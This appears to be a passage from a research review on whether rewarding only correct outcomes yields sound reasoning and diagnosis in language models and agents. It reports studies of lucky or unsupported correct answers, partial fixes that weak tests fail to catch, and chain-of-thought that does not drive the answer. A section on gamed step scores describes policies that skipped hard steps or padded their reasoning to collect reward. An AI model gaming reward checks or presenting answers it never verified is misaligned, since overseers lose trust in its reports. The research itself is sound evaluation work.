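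| Study | What counts as unsupported | Sample | Unsupported share of right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Naming a right service without linking it to the symptom by a verified path | 11 models on 500 failures | 19% |
| *DataTrace* | Naming the right cause after inspecting less than half of the evidence path | 7 models, 896 runs, 431 of them right | 17% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Passing the tests after a disorderly process | 8 models, 1,136 passing runs | 10.7% |

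Fang and colleagues studied failures caused by deliberately planted faults, so they could trace the damage from each fault to the symptom. The models named at least one right service in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About 19% of the right identifications therefore lacked a verified path. The 76.0% figure includes answers that found only one of several causes. The models named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of cases.

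Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, found a similar weakness in 5,000 runs, which tested ten combinations of agent and model on 500 failures. They gave each agent one score for the services it listed and another for the links it drew between them. Each score combines precision and recall, like Arunkumar and colleagues' exact reward, so it falls when the agent leaves out a true item or adds a false one.

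Suppose a failure spreads from the ledger to fraud screening, then to checkout. An agent that names all three services but says the failure went from the ledger to checkout, then to fraud screening, scores 1 for services and 0 for links. Lu and colleagues found that agents were worse at links than at services, even when they had named the right source. The agents drew these paths at the end of the run and didn't need to base each link on something they had looked up, so even a correct path doesn't prove that an agent investigated carefully.

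*DataTrace* relies on a record of what the agent opened, which is harder to make up afterwards. In one of its examples, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the system is using the previous day's exchange rates. The evidence path consists of the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table. Two agents blame the exchange rates, but only one has traced the error through the path. The other has read little more than the dashboard figure and a log, so it gets credit for a third of the path, and the benchmark marks its answer as a lucky guess.

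The more accurate models also gave correct but unsupported answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate of the seven, named the right cause in 68.8% of runs, and 14.8% of those answers were unsupported. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the least accurate, named it in 19.5% of runs, and 16.0% of those answers were unsupported.

An unsupported answer may be a reasonable inference from an error message rather than a guess. All 75 unsupported answers came from faults that produced an explicit error, and none of the 105 right answers about faults that silently changed a number were unsupported. In a pilot experiment on renamed database columns, where the error message showed the offending column, GPT-5 was right every time but had inspected less than half of the path in 92% of runs. It had a good reason for its answer but hadn't confirmed it. When the researchers made the description of the symptom vaguer, both accuracy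 and lucky guesses fell.

The benchmark also accepts only one evidence path per task. On 7 of its 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route to the cause could fall below the threshold. The 17% therefore measures skipped checks, and the share of real guesses is probably lower.

In the same study, researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using GRPO, with extra credit for right answers that covered the evidence better. On about 500 new tasks, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the unsupported share of right answers fell from 16.3% to 5.4%. Training the same model to imitate reference investigations lowered accuracy to 17.1% and raised the unsupported share to 52.1%. The comparison doesn't include GRPO with a reward for the right cause alone, so it's unclear whether the extra credit for evidence raised the accuracy.

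### Disorderly success in coding

Sahoo and colleagues studied runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software and hidden tests check the result. They used 47 tasks that agents had solved at least five times. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a map of known solutions, then compared every other run with it. A run scores well if it covers the steps of a known solution and moves in a sensible order from exploring the code to editing it and testing the change. Passing runs that score below a fixed threshold count as Lucky Passes.

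This measures how orderly the work was. Sahoo and colleagues never compare an agent's diagnosis with the real cause, so the agent may have found the cause in a Lucky Pass or missed it in a tidy run. Their breakdown of the 122 Lucky Passes shows more clearly what the label covers.

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 34.4% |
| Partial fix that the tests were too weak to reject | 41 | 33.6% |
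| Short fix that the agent never tested | 19 | 15.6% |
| Valid but unusual solution | 15 | 12.3% |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 4.1% |

The valid but unusual solutions shouldn't count against an agent. The partial fixes are the most relevant to this dispute, since they pass without fully solving the problem. The partial fixes and repeated attempts together make up 83 runs, or 7.3% of all passing runs.

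Signs of disorder are also an unreliable guide to a run's quality. Loops in which an agent undoes its own progress occurred in 47.6% of the best-rated runs but only 18.0% of Lucky Passes. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this kind of result to length, because the best-rated runs tended to be longer and more thorough. Blind retries were about equally common in both groups, but each episode wasted 11.4 steps in a Lucky Pass and 2.7 in a best-rated run.

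The Lucky Pass rate varied far more between models than it did in the diagnosis benchmarks, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. It was 18.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though that model succeeded in 77.3% of its attempts. Ten tasks produced 63.1% of all Lucky Passes, so the rate also depends on the choice of tasks.

### Which faults in reasoning go with wrong answers

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six open models through 48,000 simulated failures in two cloud systems. They had GPT-5 search 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 kinds of faults, such as inventing evidence or getting the order of events wrong. The average record contained about five of them. Two of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's judgments and found them reliable.

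The study doesn't report how many right answers were ungrounded, but its accuracy figures set a lower limit for some models. Each model had to name the location of the fault and the path by which the failure spread. A path counted as valid if its connections existed in the system, even if the failure hadn't taken that route. In the smaller system, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, working step by step with tools, ranked the right location first in 35% of cases but gave a valid path in only 11%. At least two thirds of its right answers therefore came with an impossible path, since valid paths could accompany at most 11 of those 35 percentage points. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 33% and 1%, so nearly all of its right answers came with an impossible path. It used the tools for exploring the system in fewer than a quarter of its runs. Llama 3.3 was right about as often, at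 36%, but gave valid paths in 62% of cases, so the same calculation sets no lower limit for it.

These agents were fairly weak at diagnosis. The best model found the location in the smaller system 36% of the time, while random guessing would have found it 10% of the time. The high rates are therefore weak evidence about stronger agents.

The reasoning faults most strongly associated with wrong answers were fixing on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to revise a belief. When one of these was present, the chance of a right answer was at least 15 percentage points lower. Clark and colleagues saw the same early fixation in much stronger agents. In one of their problems, someone sets an invalid password on a database, and the service that depends on it crashes. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory. One agent did so even though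 it had considered the password command several times and had seen that the network connection worked while the database login failed.

Relying on weak evidence, by contrast, was associated with slightly more right answers. Riddell and colleagues think this is a side effect of their set-up. Each model had to offer three hypotheses, so a poorly supported third guess could appear beside a right first one. Still, the result suggests that one bad passage in a long record doesn't show that a success was lucky.

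### What happens when agents receive a diagnosis

Giving agents the same problem with and without help can separate the value of knowing the cause from the difficulty of the problem, which comparing right and wrong diagnoses can't fully do. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, using 300 software problems, five repair agents and two models.

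Their program runs tests that fail because of the fault and tests that pass, and records details such as which conditions held and which functions the code called. It then selects the details that best separate failing runs from passing ones and lists up to ten in the order they occurred. The agent receives this "cause chain" along with the usual description of the problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 48.5% of repair attempts succeeded without the chain and 70.9% succeeded with it. For Qwen3.5, a smaller open model, the chain raised the success rate from 31.2% to 56.1%.

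This result is hard to interpret mainly because the chains came from the software developers' tests, which also determined whether a repair counted as successful. Three of the agents never saw those tests. The table shows the results with Haiku 4.5.

| Agent | Could run the developers' tests | Resolved without the chain | Resolved with the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | No | 56.0% | 67.0% |
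| SWE-agent | No | 53.3% | 71.3% |
| Agentless | No | 29.0% | 56.7% |
| AutoCodeRover | Yes | 59.7% | 70.0% |
| RepairAgent | Yes | 44.3% | 89.3% |

The chain may have helped the first three agents by passing on information from hidden tests, but that can't account for all of its benefit. The two agents that could run the tests also improved, and RepairAgent improved more than any other. When Smytzek and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 the failing tests and their output instead of the chain, it improved only 40% as much. The chain's content also mattered, since a chain from a different problem in the same project made almost no difference, and putting the items in random order removed most of the benefit.

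The chains are not necessarily correct diagnoses. They list differences between failing and passing runs, some of which may be consequences of the fault. Smytzek and colleagues didn't test whether removing any of these differences would prevent the failure. Only 55% of the chains named a file that the developers changed in their fix. With Haiku 4.5, results improved by 23.7 points on the problems with those chains and by 20.7 points on the rest, so an account of how a run goes wrong seems to help even when it doesn't identify the code that needs changing.

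Giving agents the chain occasionally hurt their results. With Haiku 4.5, agents resolved 371 attempts only with the chain and 35 only without it. In the failures examined for both models, the most common problem was a fix that covered only part of the fault, such as one of two affected methods.

The experiment supports the view that better information about a failure leads to more successful repairs. It doesn't show how often agents succeeded by luck, because Smytzek and colleagues didn't score the agents' diagnoses in the 48.5% of attempts that succeeded without a chain.

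## Does training improve the written reasoning?

Supporters of outcome-only rewards expect wrong reasoning to become rarer during training. Researchers have tested this prediction on mathematics, puzzles, chess and reading comprehension, where they can train the same model twice, once rewarding only the results and once also scoring the reasoning.

Some of these experiments measure whether the written reasoning is valid, and others measure whether the model used it to reach the answer.

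### Did the reasoning produce the answer?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define two measures. (Their first author is not the Yu of *EP-GRPO*.)

*Causal importance* measures how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers take a finished attempt, keep only the first k tokens of its reasoning and force the model to answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. They compare the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and average over every possible cut:

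causal importance = (1/T) × sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Suppose a model has to name the shop's faulty service and writes four steps of reasoning, each treated as one token. After successive steps, it gives "ledger" a probability of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the divergences from the final value are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, so causal importance is about 0.30. Another model gives "ledger" a probability of 0.9 from the first step onwards. Its causal importance is 0, however good its account of the leak, because the probability doesn't change after the first step.

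*Sufficiency* measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete any exact statement of the answer and show the remaining text to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without:

sufficiency = 1 if the reader gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

One task is to rotate a small grid of numbers by 810 degrees. A model rewarded only for its final answers wrote that this equals a 90-degree turn and described a general method, but never mentioned the numbers in the grid. A reader without the question couldn't produce the rotated grid from this reasoning, so it should score 0. Reasoning that copies out the grid and works through each operation should score 1.

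Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is right. A clear but wrong derivation leads the reader to the same wrong answer twice, so sufficiency is 1. Causal importance depends only on the model's answer, correct or not. The measures can therefore detect reasoning that the model wrote after choosing its answer, but not false causes or invalid steps.

### Forty puzzles with a reward for results

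Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and an outcome-only reward. They used 20,000 examples of each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checks, and chose tasks that the model could already solve some of the time.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short on those tasks made almost no difference to the answer. Scores that started low rarely improved. In one extreme case, a Llama model of similar size was writing "reasoning process here" by the end of its training on a number puzzle, a placeholder it had copied from the prompt.

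If the reasoning contributes nothing, a model should learn these tasks equally well without it. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out reasoning were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

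This fits Wen and colleagues' theorem, because a model that does just as well without reasoning probably gains little from reasoning correctly.

Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Both also rose in a separate run on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

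The published example from that run shows why these measures can't replace checking whether the reasoning is valid. The problem asks for the area between the graphs of y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. That region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area is also 4.5. Its reasoning was longer and more concrete than before training, but it reached the right answer by luck.

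### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

A few good examples before training made a large difference. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near 0 and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then trained it with the outcome-only reward.

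| Worked solutions | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy reached about 30% without worked solutions and roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of worked solutions. Outcome-only training therefore doesn't always make reasoning irrelevant. It seems to build on the kind of reasoning the model starts with. This matches Verma's conclusion that reinforcement learning amplifies existing behaviour.

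The researchers also tried to improve the reasoning without examples by adding one of the two measures, multiplied by a weight, to the reward for the result. A weight of 1 worked best. Adding either measure generally raised both, while final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome-only reward. Three more runs with causal importance at a weight of 0.8 also matched the outcome-only accuracy. The researchers did not repeat the sufficiency runs because each requires many paid calls to the reader model.

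A policy could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, since the reader would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues made a stricter version of the measure that also deletes any paraphrase of the question. Scores on this version still improved, so copying doesn't explain the gain.

However, the published samples suggest that the new reasoning was often wrong. A model trained with the causal importance reward wrote that the hexadecimal number 0x2 is 8 in decimal. On another problem, it had to count the swaps needed to make a string of 1s and 0s alternate, but it made up two lists of numbers and gave 557 as the answer. Nobody could predict 557 from the question, so writing it late in the reasoning probably earns a high score for causal importance. A model trained with the sufficiency reward calculated that two patterns each needed 10 swaps, then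 wrote that the minimum was −1 because the two counts were equal.

The experiment didn't measure an error rate, and a handful of samples is too few to estimate one. It shows that a developer can make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning without making them less accurate, but not that the reasoning became more valid.

### Answers that the model may remember

A model that has memorized an answer doesn't need its reasoning to reach it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) investigates this in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it on about 9,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Four people with mathematical training then looked for flaws in the solutions that ended in a correct answer.

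Some of the flaws were Miracle Steps, or unsupported leaps. In a problem about two unknown functions, for example, the model failed twice, then suddenly wrote the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. It checked the pair only for n = 1, then declared it correct for every n.

To test whether the model was recalling answers, the researchers made it answer without any written working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those on which its solutions had other kinds of flaws. This is consistent with recall, but 64 guesses is a lot, and a model may work out some answers without writing anything down. The researchers describe the link as a correlation.

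To fix this, they scored the whole solution. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The example that guided it divides the points for a proof that four points form a square: 1 for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the properties that the strategy needs and 3 for the conclusion. A student who proves only that the four sides are equal loses marks, because that is also true of a rhombus. Each rubric has to accept any valid method and require an explicit link between steps, so a Miracle Step should lose marks.

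Gemini then scored many solutions against these rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores. That model supplied the entire reward in the new training run, replacing the answer check. The baseline used the same starting model, problems and number of steps.

| At least one success in 1,024 attempts, AIME 2024 | Reward for answers | Reward from rubrics |
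|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answer and approved reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The table compares two trained models. The results don't include the model before training, so they can't show whether the reward for answers made its reasoning better or worse.

In the researchers' breakdown of flawed solutions, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 with the rubric reward. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and included more checks. In one case, the rubric-trained model correctly proved that a transformation cancels itself when applied twice, then made a slip in an unnecessary final check. The breakdown excludes every solution that Gemini gave full marks, so it omits any flaws the rubrics didn't catch.

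The human labels suggest a smaller improvement in validity than these figures do. To test Gemini as a judge, people examined correct answers from both models. They found sound reasoning in 251 of 403 solutions (62%) from the answer-trained model and 304 of 457 (67%) from the rubric-trained model. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions mainly because it produced more correct answers, each of which was only slightly more likely to have sound reasoning. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even a modest difference in the number of sound solutions can determine whether a hard problem has any.

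### When a flawed success helps and when it hurts

A problem on the 2024 AIME requires finding the sum of the numbers in an unknown set. The correct set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which sums to 55. A model that Ding and colleagues studied miscounted and settled on {1, 2, ..., 10}, although its own check had failed. It still got the right answer because that set also sums to 55.

Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout the run about 30% of its correct solutions contained an invalid step. In a second run, they gave these flawed solutions the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but did better later. They conclude that rewarding flawed solutions helps while the model can rarely produce a sound one, because it at least moves the model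 towards right answers. They think that once the model can produce sound solutions more often, rewarding flawed ones reinforces bad habits and holds it back.

Their method, *FAPO*, therefore gives a reward of 1 to a sound success, 0 to a flawed success and −1 to a failure. These two groups of ten attempts show how GRPO's treatment of flawed successes then changes as the policy improves.

| Stage | Sound | Flawed | Failed | Mean reward | Flawed success minus mean |
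|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 3 | 5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Late | 5 | 3 | 2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Training encourages flawed successes while failures outnumber sound successes, and discourages them once the balance reverses. More generally, if the penalty for a flaw is λ, a flawed success earns 1 − λ and its advantage turns negative when

(number of sound successes) / (number of failures) > 2/λ − 1

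With λ = 1, the turning point is a ratio of 1. A correct answer always gets a higher reward than a failed attempt, even when its reasoning is flawed.

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect flaws, using labels from the larger Qwen3-32B. They then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, one with the ordinary reward and one with *FAPO*. The detector added less than 20% to the training time. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

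| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, *FAPO* | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary reward | Flawed share, *FAPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Accuracy and validity both improved, although the flawed share barely changed on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest. Qwen3-32B judged these solutions and also supplied the labels for the detector, so the policy may have learned to avoid only the flaws that Qwen3-32B detects. People checked 20 correct answers per model on each test and found 15 flawed solutions out of 60 with the ordinary reward and 9 out of 60 with *FAPO*. This agrees with the improvement Qwen3-32B found, but the samples are small.

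Harsher penalties for flawed successes raised the score further. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the score was 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 when a flawed success earned 1/3, 36.8 when it earned 0 and 39.6 when it earned −1/3. These rewards follow from the formula above, but the λ values published beside two of the scores don't fit it. At −1/3, training starts to discourage flawed successes when there are only half as many sound solutions as failures. Flawed successes may therefore be useful for a shorter time than the default setting implies.

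### Claims that a program can check

Language models judged the reasoning in these mathematics experiments, but in chess a program can check many of the claims directly. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught two 8-billion-parameter models to analyse a position in a fixed format. The model lists candidate moves, notes whether each one captures a piece or gives check, estimates its chance of winning and predicts how play will continue. It then chooses a move.

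From that starting point, the researchers trained one copy of each model with a reward for the format and the move alone. Another copy used *verifiable process supervision*, which adds a score for the claims:

reward = format + quality of the move + λ × sum over k of (w_k × r_k)

Here r_k is the score for one type of claim, checked against a chess engine, and λ sets the total weight of the claims. The weights w_k shift during training towards the types of claim the model gets wrong most often. Before a minimum is applied, each weight is proportional to exp((1 − μ_k)/T), where μ_k is the model's recent average score on that type of claim and T controls how much the weights differ.

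| Model | Training | Found the best move | Average error in win rate | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Format only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
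| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

When rewarded only for the move, both models played much better, but their analysis became less accurate. In more than two thirds of positions, the Llama model didn't choose the move its own analysis rated highest, so the analysis can't have determined its choice in the way it appeared to. Adding a score for the claims corrected this without weakening the play.

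The models improved largely on the claims that earned them rewards, so the result mainly shows that they can learn to state those claims accurately. Agreement between the analysis and the move also doesn't prove that the analysis came first, because a model could choose a move and then give it the highest win rate.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on grade-school mathematics with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. After initial training on format, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the conclusion of the model's own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The rate of correct arithmetic in the steps rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although the paper's abstract describes it as degrading. When the reward also scored the steps, accuracy was 76.3%, agreement between answers and reasoning was 88.9%, and the rate of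 correct arithmetic was 90.5%.

These experiments come closer than the rubrics to scoring a diagnosis in software, where a developer can check specific claims against a planted fault.

### Sentences checked against a text

In reading comprehension, the written reasoning can be checked against the source text. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions about a passage. They call a sentence in the reasoning *faithful* if the passage supports it. This is a form of validity, and it doesn't mean that the model used the sentence to reach its answer.

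Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave supported answers to 67.4% of questions about a set of news articles, but the passage supported every sentence of its reasoning in only 6% of cases. Some unsupported sentences were harmless filler, so the researchers also checked the sentences that affected the answer. They removed sentences one at a time, found the one whose removal made the answer least likely, and traced its influence back through the reasoning. This "key path" was fully supported in 39.1% of cases. It is the only measure in these experiments that tests both whether the passage supports the reasoning and whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

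During training with a reward for answers, the share of supported answers rose while the share of supported key paths fell. The new method gives all the reasoning −1 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is correct, each sentence receives 1 when a separate checking model finds support for it in the passage and −1 when it doesn't, apart from penalties for length and repetition. The training program also cuts off an attempt at its first unsupported sentence and has the model try again from there, so GRPO can compare two endings with the same beginning.

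Averaged over five sets of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results were:

| Training | Supported answers | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Reward for answers | 74.8% | 38.9 |
| *FSPO*, an earlier method that scores steps | 69.4% | 54.3 |
| Score for each sentence | 81.0% | 56.8 |

The comparison with the reward for answers probably overstates the new method's advantage. Training on correct answers shouldn't make a model less accurate, yet it did here, and it lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 20 points. The baseline may have been a poor training run. *FSPO* is a fairer comparison for accuracy, and the new method beats it by 2.5 points.

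Nie and colleagues also tested whether unsupported reasoning matters when the answer is right. They collected such cases and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported statements. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them. That rate is high partly because they kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time. Still, it shows that a model can misread something, answer correctly, and then give unsupported answers to later questions. A false diagnosis can similarly cause problems later, even after a successful restart.

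### How policies gamed the step scores

Some of these policies exploited the new scores. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding the proportion of steps before the first error. The model began to write only the steps it was likely to get right and to skip the difficult ones, which produced the leaps in reasoning that the score was supposed to prevent. Accuracy improved early in the run and then stalled. *FAPO*'s simpler penalty for any flaw avoided this problem.

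By contrast, Nie and colleagues' model padded its reasoning with true sentences that added nothing, because each one earned a reward. Penalties for extra sentences and for long sentences fixed this, but the method depends heavily on them. Without the penalty for extra sentences, the accuracy score fell from 56.8 to 44.7. Without the penalty for long sentences, it fell to 32.7, and without either penalty, training collapsed.

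Another approach uses the reasoning score to choose which attempts to train on, rather than adding it to the reward. *Beyond Correctness* keeps correct answers whose steps score well and wrong answers whose steps score badly. This gave over 4% better accuracy than blending the reasoning score with the score for the final answer. A policy may still learn to write steps that merely score well, since the step scores determine which correct answers are kept, but a high step score can't earn a reward for a wrong answer.

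### Why Wen and colleagues saw more improvement

Wen and colleagues found many more sound solutions after outcome-only training. In most of the later experiments, which measured different things, the training left the reasoning flawed or made it worse.

| Study | What it measures | Effect of rewarding results alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Validity, by a language model judge | Many more sound solutions; their share of correct answers rose on one contest and fell on another |
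| Ding and colleagues | Validity, by a language model judge | Flawed share stayed near 30% |
| *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* | Validity, by a language model judge and people | No measurement before training |
| Kim and colleagues | Validity of specific claims, and whether the choice agrees with them | Win-rate estimates and agreement got worse in chess |
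| Nie and colleagues | Support from the passage, including for sentences that affect the answer | Answers improved, key reasoning got worse |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether the model used the reasoning, and whether a reader can follow it | Each measure fell on almost half the tasks |

Part of the disagreement arises because Wen and colleagues' main measure counts sound solutions, while Ding and colleagues' calculates the share of correct solutions that are sound. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while the flawed share of its correct solutions stays at 30%. Sound solutions then rise from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and correct but flawed solutions rise from 6% to 18%. Wen and colleagues' measure would show a large improvement, and Ding and colleagues' would show none.

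The tasks also differ. Contest problems are hard to solve without working through them, so sound reasoning has a clear advantage, but many of the puzzles didn't require written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained on difficult mathematics instead, both of their measures rose, which brings their results closer to those of Wen and colleagues.

Model size may also matter. Wen and colleagues' main model had 32 billion parameters, while the puzzle, chess and reading experiments used models with 8 billion or fewer. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks than the smaller models did, although causal importance was still near 0 on some tasks.

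The judges also differ in what they count as a flaw. Wen and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same problems with an outcome reward. On AIME 2024, Wen and colleagues' judge rejected 42% of the trained model's correct answers, while Ding and colleagues' judge found flaws in 15.5%. The training runs weren't identical, but the difference in judges probably explains part of such a large gap. In the rubric study, Gemini was a strict judge. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions people considered sound and approved only 9 of the 304 they considered flawed. It is therefore safer to compare two models under the same judge than to compare flaw rates between studies.

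The difference between tasks matters most for software repair. An agent can fix some faults by restarting every service, without diagnosing them, much as models solved the puzzles without reasoning. Wen and colleagues' results on contest problems are therefore weak evidence that outcome-only training would improve the diagnosis of such faults.

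## Does scoring the diagnosis change how agents debug?

An agent that works on a live system has to find its own evidence, so training can change what it looks at as well as what it writes. In 2026, four teams trained tool-using agents with rewards based on more than whether a test passed. One team rewarded agents for identifying the right cause, and another ranked repairs by how sensibly the agent had worked. A third penalized wasted steps, and a fourth used a language model to score every decision in an investigation.

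### A planted cause that a program can check

When an online advertisement stops selling, its owner may never learn why, because several possible causes often change at once. Sun and colleagues therefore used a simulator that generates a campaign's daily figures and applies one of 12 causes to the second half of the period. For example, a rival might bid more for the same viewers, or the product might run out of stock. The twelfth option is that nothing happened and the figures moved by chance.

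The simulator picks a cause and hides it from the agent. The agent gets four tables of data, which it can search with short programs, and has to name the cause. If the cause affects only one segment of the audience, such as mobile users in the United States, the agent has to name the segment too. A separate program accepts a case only if the data contain clear signs of the chosen cause and rule out the alternatives.

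The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.65 × A + 0.30 × F + 0.05 × format

A is partial credit. It is 0 if the cause is wrong. If the cause is right and affects a particular segment,

A = 0.5 + 0.5 × (attributes in both the answer and the truth) / (attributes in either)

A is 1 when the answer gives the right cause and there is no segment to name. F is a bonus of 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format part rewards an answer that the scoring program can read.

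Suppose mobile users in the United States have seen an advertisement so often that fewer of them click on it, which advertisers call creative fatigue. An agent that names this cause but gives the segment only as "United States" has found one of the segment's two attributes. Its partial credit is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 and it gets no bonus, so its reward is 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.05 ≈ 0.54. Other answers to this case would earn the following rewards.

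| Answer | Partial credit (A) | Bonus (F) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative fatigue, United States, mobile | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Creative fatigue, United States | 0.75 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Creative fatigue, United States, desktop | 0.67 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Creative fatigue, wrong country, desktop | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| A rival's bids, United States, mobile | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The bonus gives an agent more reason to look for the missing attribute. An agent that adds a device to "United States" gains 0.46 if it is right and loses 0.05 if it is wrong, so even a guess raises its expected reward if the chance of being right is above about 10%. With partial credit alone, the guess would need a 25% chance. The only large loss, 0.46, comes from naming a second attribute when the true segment has just one.

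### More complete diagnoses and more false alarms

Sun and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to imitate 1,200 investigations in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, had reached the right answer. Then they trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight attempts per case. The table shows the share of completely correct answers on 235 new cases.

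| Training | All cases | One-attribute segments | Two-attribute segments | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Imitation | 0.637 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Imitation, then partial credit | 0.596 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Imitation, then partial credit and bonus | 0.757 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Partial credit and bonus, no imitation | 0.434 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

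Whether a diagnosis score helps can depend on its details. With partial credit alone, the model did slightly worse after reinforcement learning than it had after imitation. Adding the bonus raised the result from 0.596 to 0.757, above the 0.686 that Claude Opus 5 reached without special training. The model also got better at finding second attributes. When it had named the right cause and the true segment included a device, it gave the right device in 66 of 94 attempts, compared with 14 of 39 after imitation alone.

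The same training made the model worse at recognising that nothing was wrong. On the 20 cases without a fault, it gave the right answer in 76 of 100 attempts after imitation but only 49 after reinforcement learning with the bonus. The reward may encourage this because a false alarm and a missed fault both earn 0.05. If most training cases contain a fault, as 215 of the 235 test cases did, naming a fault earns more on average when the evidence is unclear. At the online shop, such an agent might blame a healthy service for an ordinary dip in payments and send the engineers to repair it.

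The number of tool calls changed little during reinforcement learning. Imitation had cut the average from 22.05 to 10.75, and reinforcement learning with the bonus raised it only to 11.73. The later gain in accuracy therefore didn't come from many more tool calls, but the count doesn't show whether the model chose better ones or read the results more carefully.

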